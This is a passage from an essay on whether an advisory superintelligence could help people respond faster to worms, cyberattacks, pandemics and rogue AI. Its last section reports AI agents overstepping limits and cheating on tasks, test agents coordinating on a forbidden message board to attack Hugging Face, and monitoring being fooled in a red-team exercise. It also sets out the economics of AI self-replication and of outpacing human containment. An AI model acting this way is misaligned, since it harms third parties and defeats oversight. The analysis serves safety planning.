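The real Code Red was slower than the simulated one. It doubled about every 37 minutes, so by the window formula it needed about seven hours to reach 1% of its targets. According to *Internet Quarantine*, administrators in 2001 could not routinely intervene within 24 hours, and most of the affected machines remained vulnerable for sixteen days. A drafting oracle could have given operators a filter in the first few minutes, leaving them several hours to test it, approve it and switch it on. Advice would probably have helped more against Code Red than against the other worms considered here, because people were too slow by hours and could have closed that gap.

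No adviser could help people respond in time to the fastest worm that researchers have simulated, because it would spread before they could read a warning. Granneman, in *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a 2004 paper by Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver in which the worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

A worm can also spread quickly and do its damage later. Moore and his colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated version of Slammer might have stopped scanning once it ran out of targets and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. They thought defenders would have needed hours or days to identify such an attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. People would have been too slow to stop the infections, but an alerting oracle that noticed the dormant copies could still have given them time to prevent the damage.

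Many attackers break into one organisation and work their way through its network rather than spreading across the internet. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test of how well AI can do it. The institute built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, ending in a complete takeover. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first AI to finish. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts a month later.

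Twenty hours would give defenders who notice the attack early some time to discuss what to do. An AI that worked ten times as fast as a person would cut this to two hours. AISI measured completed steps and computing budgets, not hours, so its results don't establish how long an attack would take. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

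There are other reasons not to assume that every attack will soon take minutes. The research group Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). In the documented cases, people still chose the targets. But AI's cyber capabilities are improving quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

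Espionage can be much slower. Rapid7 also described a campaign with links to North Korea that targeted South Korean car and media companies and probably began in early 2025. When an intruder stays for months, managers have time to check advice, argue about it and coordinate with other companies, and an oracle would save the most time by detecting the intruder. Managers may lose that time once the intruder realises they are responding, because someone who has quietly copied files for a year could delete the originals in minutes. A good plan would therefore have everything ready before the defenders visibly respond.

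### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

So many machines were vulnerable to Slammer because their owners hadn't installed an available patch, not because the flaw was unknown. The security researcher David Litchfield discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the public learned of it. Owners had about six months to install the patch. An oracle could have told them to hurry, and perhaps persuaded some of them, but they didn't need it to find a remedy.

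A more recent case is PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years before a single researcher using AI did months' worth of analysis in a week. A cloud company detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October 2026. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October, and every website owner then had to install it. The table shows where an oracle could have saved time. In the table, "maintainers" are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software.

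| Step | Who has to act | What an oracle could save |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | A researcher | Nearly all the time |
| Confirm that it is real and serious | The maintainers | Most of the time, if they can repeat a demonstration |
| Write a patch | The maintainers | Nearly all the time |
| Test and release the patch | The maintainers | Some of the time |
| Find the machines that need it | Every owner | Most of the time, if the owner keeps good records |
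| Test and install it | Every owner | Little |

The last two steps are slow. The same article cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Attackers are much faster. Among the serious flaws that Rapid7 saw newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026, exploitation came an average of three days after public disclosure. Even if an oracle had supplied a perfect patch at the moment of disclosure, owners who took 43 days to install it would have left attackers about 40 days to break in.

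Part of the delay comes from fitting a patch to each system. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes an estimate by IBM and Red Hat that fixing a hypothetical flaw in a widely used Java tool separately in 285,000 applications could take 5.7 million hours of engineering work, or 20 hours per application. A drafting oracle could do much of this work, but owners would still want to test the result on the systems they depend on. Vendors can shorten the wait by installing updates automatically, but a faulty update can then reach millions of machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

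An oracle could save owners more time by telling them which patches they can safely leave for later. Attackers never use most flaws. Google's researchers observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). At that rate, attackers would exploit about 25 of the 10,740 flaws disclosed in August. A hospital with a list of those 25 could assign all its engineers to fixing them. The list would go out of date if attackers noticed that everyone had fixed the same flaws and switched to others, but switching would at least slow them down.

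Releasing a patch also starts a race, because attackers can study it to learn which flaw it fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret until a patch is ready protects users less than it did. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the number of flaws Google saw attackers exploit rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Google suggested that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and that AI might have helped. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. An oracle that finds a flaw and writes the patch therefore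 protects owners who install it promptly, but it may increase the danger to everyone else.

### The backlog of flaws that AI has found

Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners have run something close to a trial of superhuman advice about software flaws. In Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, while Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the open-source search had produced 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic concluded that security was now limited by people's capacity to verify, report and patch flaws, rather than by the ability to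 find them.

More than five months later, most of the reported flaws still had no known patch. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The security company VulnCheck reported a lower share in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, or 0.6%.

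The 0.6% figure is a poor measure of how maintainers respond because it includes thousands of findings that nobody had yet reported to them. One in eight is fairer, though it also includes recent reports that maintainers had hardly had time to read. Neither count is very reliable. VulnCheck noticed in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. Even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws, and the patches don't protect users until they install them.

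A superintelligent oracle could shorten this queue by sending fewer mistaken reports. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received a little over 400 reports in a year, but only 43 led to a published vulnerability. They explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that a wrong report takes about as much expert attention as a correct one, and sometimes more. If an oracle had sent them only the 43 real flaws, each with a demonstration and a draft patch, it would have spared them most of the work of reviewing reports, though they would still have had to test and release 43 fixes.

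Organisations that control their own software can use this kind of advice much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Much of the open-source delay therefore comes from how people organise and fund the work. A government could pay more maintainers before an attack, and an oracle could advise it on which projects need them most.

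Without those people, an oracle that found every flaw at once would only lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws. Its operators could release the findings at a pace maintainers could handle, starting with the flaws attackers are most likely to find on their own. The rest would stay open in the meantime, and anyone who stole the list would know thousands of ways into other people's computers. Developers could shorten the list by rewriting old programs to eliminate whole classes of flaw, but they would have to start well before an attack.

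## Engineered pandemics

People usually take days to pass on a virus, so defenders have weeks to respond to an outbreak that doubles every three days, compared with about two minutes for the Slammer worm. That is enough time to read an oracle's advice, argue about it and act. But a vaccine takes months to test and, unlike a software patch, can't be sent over a network.

### From genome to vaccine in eleven months

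Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not authorize the vaccine until 18 December. The table divides up the 342 days from genome to authorization. The last column gives rough estimates of the time saved if an oracle had given perfect advice from the first day and the rules had stayed the same.

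| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Days that perfect advice could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 2 |
| Make a first batch and get permission to test it | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Few |
| Small trials of safety, dose and immune response | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | About 70 |
| Large trial of protection | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | About 38 |
| Review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | Few |

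The small trials started with 45 healthy volunteers and produced their first results after nine weeks. If Moderna had known the right dose in January, it could have prepared the large trial in the meantime and started it as soon as the early results suggested the vaccine was safe. With the other time savings, the eleven months would have shrunk to about seven and a half. Hardly any of this 1.5-fold speed-up comes from designing the vaccine faster, because people did that in two days.

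Manufacturing has no row because it overlapped with the trials. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and spread their money over many candidates because some were bound to fail. Merck abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021, and the German company CureVac's first vaccine was only 48% effective. An oracle that knew which vaccines would work could have told governments to devote factories and raw materials to those from the start. This might have saved more lives than a faster trial, since vaccines were scarce in most of the world for much of 2021.

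Delivery was slow too. The US government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then. The share of American adults who were fully vaccinated did not reach half until late May 2021, five months after the FDA's decision.

### Waiting for volunteers to fall ill

Moderna's large trial took so long partly because the company had to wait for volunteers to catch COVID-19. About 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, half in each group, and went back to their normal lives. The trial was event-driven, which means it would end after a set number of illnesses instead of on a set date. Moderna planned to wait for 151 cases, with earlier looks at the data after 53 and 106.

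Suppose the trial needs E cases and has n people in each group. If an unvaccinated volunteer has a chance λ of falling ill on any given day, and the vaccine prevents a share v of illnesses, the expected wait is

**t = E / (n × λ × (2 − v))**

If a vaccine is 95% effective and unvaccinated people have a one in 10,000 chance of falling ill each day, a trial with 15,000 people in each group takes 96 days to reach 151 cases. If the risk doubles, it takes 48 days. If restrictions cut the risk to a fifth, it takes about sixteen months, so a country that controls its outbreak well is a poor place to test a vaccine. A trial of a useless vaccine would reach 151 cases in 50 days, because the vaccinated group would fall ill as often as the unvaccinated group.

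An oracle that correctly predicts that the vaccine works cannot make these cases appear sooner, but it can suggest looking at the data earlier. With a 95% effective vaccine, about 19 of the first 20 cases should be in the placebo group. If the vaccine were useless, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be one in 50,000. Looking after 20 cases would shorten the wait from 96 days to 13.

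In 2020 this would have helped less than it seems. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and counted cases only from two weeks after the second. The FDA wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose, so that side effects had time to appear. Even if everyone had joined on the first day, the dosing and follow-up would have taken about 88 days, 38 fewer than the trial took. By then, cases were no longer the main constraint. Because the epidemic had grown so much, Moderna's first interim analysis, on 16 November, included 95 cases instead of the planned 53, and 90 of them were in the placebo group.

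Regulators could change the rules and approve a vaccine on the oracle's word. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. The developers later reported that it was 92% effective, although outside scientists questioned their data. A regulator with a trustworthy oracle would take a much smaller risk. The oracle might even know about dangers that a trial would miss. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000. But the regulator would have to be very sure of the oracle before approving an untested vaccine for billions of healthy people.

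Researchers can also deliberately infect volunteers in a challenge trial. In a British study that began in March 2021, they put the virus into the noses of young, unvaccinated volunteers, and 18 of 34 became infected. At that rate, a trial with 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated people would produce about ten infections in the unvaccinated group within a couple of weeks. Researchers would first need to prepare the virus safely and find a suitable dose, and they could infer little about the elderly from results in healthy young adults. If an engineered pathogen killed a third of its victims and had no treatment, such a trial would be hard to justify.

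### The 100 Days Mission and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

After COVID-19, the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale use within 100 days of a pandemic threat being declared. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines on this schedule could have saved more than eight million lives. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development.

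The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the goal as "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks had moved to a later phase of trials since the previous edition. Research funding for priority diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two diseases the Secretariat had just added, fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. In August 2025 the US government, the largest funder, ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccine.

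Money is one of several bottlenecks. Developers of diagnostic tests struggle to get samples, countries have different rules for approval, and governments have hardly tested their systems for starting a response quickly. An oracle could design vaccine candidates for every known family of viruses and draft a common set of approval rules, but it could not make governments share samples, adopt the rules or pay for factories.

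A natural outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been testing the system since May 2026. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine. Developers moved quickly at first, and a vaccine had entered human trials by 23 July, according to Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026). But even if the hundred days began at the end of May, they ran out on 8 September. By 13 September the country had over 7,200 confirmed cases, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

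CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that a large trial called Tumaini was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October. It began later that month with Ervebo, a vaccine already licensed against the better-known Zaire ebolavirus. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that a vaccine made for Bundibugyo joined the trial on 30 November, when there were over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. Officials could probably have saved some of this time by approving a trial protocol before the outbreak.

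Tumaini's volunteers are recruited from the contacts of confirmed patients, an approach called ring vaccination. This speeds up an event-driven trial because cases accumulate faster. If, say, 2% of unvaccinated contacts fall ill within three weeks, 1,000 of them would produce 20 cases, compared with about two among 1,000 people with the one-in-10,000 daily risk used above. Even so, the World Health Organization (WHO) expected no vaccine results until early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

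The oracle might have been most useful for determining whether Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo, which people could not answer in May. WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026) notes that laboratory and animal tests suggest some protection. A reliable answer could have let health workers start taking an existing vaccine months before the trial began, or kept trial places from going to a vaccine that did not work against Bundibugyo. But the article also describes violence against health workers and new cases among unmonitored people. Advice could help with those problems only if there were enough staff who could safely follow it.

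### Starting restrictions a week earlier

Until a vaccine arrives, people can slow an outbreak by keeping apart, which requires no factories. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how much an earlier start would have helped. They simulated all 3,142 US counties, linked them with data on people's movements, and used reported cases and deaths to estimate how readily the virus spread in each area. Transmission fell after restrictions began around 15 March 2020, and the researchers reran the simulation with the same fall starting on 8 March.

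In that rerun, the country avoided 601,667 confirmed cases (53%) and 32,335 deaths (49%) by 3 May, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*. The New York area avoided 73% of its cases and 78% of its deaths. An early draft of the study, which gave slightly larger reductions for starting one week earlier, found that starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 89% of both cases and deaths nationwide.

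Simulations for England give similar results. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, starting measures a week earlier reduces confirmed cases by 74% and total deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June. It also shortens full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

The growth formula explains why a week matters so much. According to *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections and deaths if early growth is steady. By this rule, England's 74% corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half days.

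These studies assume that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. By 8 March the United States had reported only about twenty deaths, and many people might have ignored an order to stay at home. Pei and his colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified public compliance, economic worries and how officials reach decisions. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, its review of the draft, the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium also objected that the model lumps all the measures together and applies mainly to large cities. The model therefore gives officials little help in choosing between closing schools and closing bars, whereas an oracle could have told them which to close.

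The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, 45 days before the restrictions in the model, but officials didn't know how deadly the virus was, how often people without symptoms spread it, or how many Americans already had it. Waiting for better information can be sensible, but *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that a fast epidemic leaves "effectively no time to learn" before a decision. An oracle could learn far more from the first few hundred patients' records than human experts could. If that had persuaded governors to act on 8 March, acting a week earlier would have been worth more than any likely improvement in vaccine design. But they might have read the oracle's forecast and still waited until they saw deaths in their own states.

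### How a deliberate release could be worse

Natural pandemics usually start in one place. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) considers a deliberate release at several travel hubs at once. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks such an outbreak would spread considerably faster than COVID-19 did, and that so many separate clusters might be hard to contain even with strict lockdowns. Officials would have no single city to isolate, and other countries would have no time to learn from the first one affected.

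A release like this would also leave defenders less time to contain the outbreak. If sixteen similar clusters exist when somebody notices the first, there are already sixteen times as many cases as in a single cluster. That is four doublings, so defenders lose twelve days if cases double every three days. They would still have weeks, but a response only just fast enough to contain one cluster would be too late.

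Esvelt's main objection to relying on vaccines is that they would arrive after the virus. He accepts that scientists can design an mRNA-type vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a pathogen. But he points out that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would have come too late for those people, and distribution to everyone else would only have begun at that point.

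Omicron may exaggerate the problem. Most governments made little effort to stop it, because many people already had some immunity and it was milder than earlier variants. They would surely try harder against something that killed a third of its victims, and people would be more willing to stay at home. But an engineered pathogen might also resist existing drugs, and scientists have never made an effective vaccine against some natural viruses, such as HIV. An oracle might succeed where they failed, though it could not test the result any faster. For these reasons Esvelt puts more weight on preventing infection, with protective equipment and clean indoor air, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA to make an attack harder.

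He also proposes sequencing all the genetic material in airport wastewater every day and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. Covering all 328 US ports of entry might cost less than a billion dollars a year. This would give an alerting oracle the live data it needs, including data on pathogens that doctors haven't recognised because the symptoms are mild or slow to appear. If cases double every three days, an alarm at 100 infections instead of 1,000 would give defenders ten more days.

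### When people can use the answer straight away

The best argument for an oracle in a pandemic is that some remedies are already available. Hospitals around the world had dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, when COVID-19 appeared, but experts disagreed about whether steroids would help or harm these patients. In June 2020 a large British trial found that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and British hospitals adopted it almost immediately. Nobody had to build a factory or persuade the public, so nearly all of the delay came from not knowing that the drug worked. An oracle could have recommended it in January. Doctors would still have wanted evidence, but they could have started a trial of the right drug at once.

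Knowing how the virus spreads would have helped in the same way. In March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it did not clearly state until 2021 that the virus could spread through the air indoors. With better advice, people would have started opening windows a year earlier.

The oracle could even advise people individually. Esvelt describes a phone system that warns users when the infection reaches a friend of a friend, so they can be careful before it reaches them. He thinks ordinary contact tracing would probably fail against influenza because people often pass it on about two and a half days after catching it. The earlier warning avoids this problem if people act on it.

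How many of them must do so depends on the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect R others, a share c of people follow the advice, and following it prevents a share e of the infections they would cause. The outbreak shrinks if

**R × (1 − c × e) < 1**

If R is 3 and the advice prevents 80% of infections, more than 83% of people have to follow it for the outbreak to shrink. If R is 5, even full compliance only stops the growth. A better plan from the oracle could help a good deal. If it prevented 95% of infections, 70% compliance would be just about enough for an R of 3. Advice that is easier to follow would help too, and even partial compliance slows the outbreak and gives factories more time.

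CEPI's plan from 2027 is to secure access to regional capacity for manufacturing one to two billion vaccine doses. At two doses each, that would cover between half a billion and a billion of the world's more than eight billion people. An oracle could advise on who should get the first doses. Esvelt estimates that about a tenth of Americans keep the country supplied with food, water, power, policing, healthcare and critical goods. Protecting that group first might prevent a disaster from becoming a collapse, but the other nine-tenths would still have to wait.

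Some of them would refuse the vaccine. In Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026), CEPI head Richard Hatchett worries that growing hostility to vaccines could reduce uptake in a future pandemic. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With an R of 3 and a vaccine that prevents 90% of infections, the outbreak shrinks if 75% of people accept it. At 70%, each infected person still infects an average of 1.11 others, and the outbreak keeps growing unless people also keep some of the restrictions.

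## Rogue AI that copies itself against containment by humans

Unlike a virus, a rogue AI might change its behaviour when officials announce a plan to contain it. It could also multiply much faster, because copying an AI system means copying files. But defenders would have one advantage they lack in a pandemic, because every copy has to run on a computer that somebody owns and pays to power.

### What limits replication

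The most important files in an AI system hold its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Suppose they take up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying them takes

**8,000 / 10 = 800 seconds**

which is a little over 13 minutes. If every copy immediately made another, one copy would become a billion in under seven hours.

A rogue AI can't run on a billion machines at once, because the world doesn't have that many machines capable of running it, and a copied file does nothing until it runs. A terabyte of model weights would fill the memory of about thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) lists hardware among the barriers for a rogue frontier system, meaning one as capable as the best available. Such a system would first need to obtain or recreate its own weights,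 and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. A criminal who deliberately releases a smaller AI as a worm faces fewer barriers, so the AI that spreads most easily is likely to be a less capable one.

So growth depends mainly on how quickly the copies can get computers, which they would have to rent or steal. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (METR, 2023) describes a loop in which an AI earns money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spends it on running more copies, which earn more money. The copies could also pay to run faster or to improve themselves. This scenario does not require the AI to escape from its developer by itself, because somebody might steal or leak its weights.

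A simple model shows how fast this loop could turn. Let w be what a copy earns per day, c what it pays per day for its computers, and S the upfront cost of setting up another copy. If the copies reinvest everything they have left over, their number grows at the rate

**g = (w − c) / S**

The table assumes that a copy's computers cost $800 a day and that setting up another costs $24,000. Both figures are illustrative.

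| Earnings per copy per day | Surplus per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | −$100 | None, because the copies can't pay their bills |
| $1,000 | $200 | 83 days |
| $2,000 | $1,200 | 14 days |
| $5,000 | $4,200 | 4 days |

If the copies doubled in number every 14 days, defenders would only have to remove a little over 5% of them per day to shrink the population. Growth would probably also slow without intervention, as more copies competed for the same work and pushed up the price of the chips they run on.

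Copies that run on hacked machines pay no rent and could spread as fast as a computer worm, at least until they ran out of suitable, poorly protected machines. But the owner of a machine worth $800 a day is quite likely to notice that someone else is using it.

METR returned to the subject in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), whose authors disagreed over whether such agents would reach a dangerous scale. Their disagreement is understandable, because the outcome depends on how much a rogue AI would earn, and nobody has reliable figures for that. In the table, an AI that earns $700 a day dies out, while one that earns $2,000 a day multiplies about 90-fold in three months.

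Shutting down a server removes the copies of an AI on it, so the number of copies falls if defenders do this faster than the copies can replace themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers no longer works and people may be unable to regain control. This seems too strong as a general rule, but it would be true of an AI that acquires computers faster than people can find them.

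### What controlled tests have found

AISI's *RepliBench* tests some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of a model's weights, copying a model onto new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. In the first trials, five frontier models succeeded at many individual tasks but struggled with the identity checks that banks and similar businesses carry out. The researchers concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat.

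Scores have risen quickly on the 11 of the 20 groups of tests for which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computers) and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them.

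These scores are weaker evidence of real-world ability than their rise might suggest, because an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again, but failed attempts would give defenders more chances to notice it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI had by then seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that frontier agents have attempted self-replication in controlled evaluations.

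The test results are also more than a year old and may be out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* described GPT-5's limits as reassuring because the model could complete software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, while autonomous replication was thought to require tasks lasting weeks. Less than a year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue AI would need to survive while people were looking for it.

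### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed whether AI agents inside the companies that build them already had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies use and monitor them.

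It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to the written reasoning that current models need for hard tasks. As for motive, METR found that agents routinely cheated or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

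The finding is fairly reassuring about early 2026, but METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The finding is also limited because the companies could withdraw from the exercise unannounced and remove confidential details from the report, though they had no right to approve it as a whole.

The finding also depends on the company making an effort. Somebody has to decide that there is something to investigate and make a shutdown a high priority. Events at OpenAI that summer showed how long this can take.

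### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
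| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Staff take the affected system offline and block the weaknesses they find |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
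| 19 July | A third alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin to stop the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible |
| 29 July | They find and shut down one more version |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had joined an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had not copied themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and these were the ones that found the board. This is therefore little evidence of how fast an AI could replicate, but better evidence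 of how fast copies could organise. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator, but it handed out only about a tenth of the assignments during its active periods, so removing it would probably not have stopped the others.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then, but OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so its staff can't have stopped the runs in response.

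On 27 June, a strict oracle might have prevented the whole incident. Staff already knew that agents in the test were exchanging messages and using a shared system to reach other parts of the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. If they had asked an oracle whether to stop the test, it could have told them to stop and explained what to fix before the next one. They could have acted on that advice the same day, two weeks before the break-in. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response were still unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Staff lacked knowledge that they could easily have acted on, which makes this one of the better cases for an oracle that only gives advice.

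The shutdown was easy to carry out because OpenAI ran the models on computers it controlled. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they stopped when OpenAI stopped the test. This fits METR's finding that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown. Even so, after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it needed nine days to find the last version of the model. If a rogue AI had copies in thirty countries, defenders would have to do the same search on computers that belong to other people.

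One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. But it was a mild one, because the agents showed no sign of trying to survive the test.

### One minute against six hours

Suppose a rogue AI that wants to survive can change its plans every minute, while the committee responsible for stopping it meets every six hours. The AI can change its plans 360 times between meetings. The American air force officer John Boyd similarly argued that in combat, the side that observes, decides and acts faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

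The danger for the committee is that its plan will be out of date by the time anyone carries it out. If each of the AI's n moves has a probability q of spoiling the plan, and the moves are independent, the plan remains usable with probability

**P = (1 − q)ⁿ**

| Time between human decisions | Moves by the AI | Plan still usable if q = 1% | Plan still usable if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 90% | 99% |
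| 1 hour | 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 6 hours | 360 | 3% | 70% |

If one in a hundred of the rogue AI's moves spoils the containment plan, a committee that meets every six hours will almost always act too late, and one that meets hourly has slightly better than even odds of acting in time. An oracle that answers in a second doesn't change this by itself, because the six hours are the time people take to meet, argue and agree.

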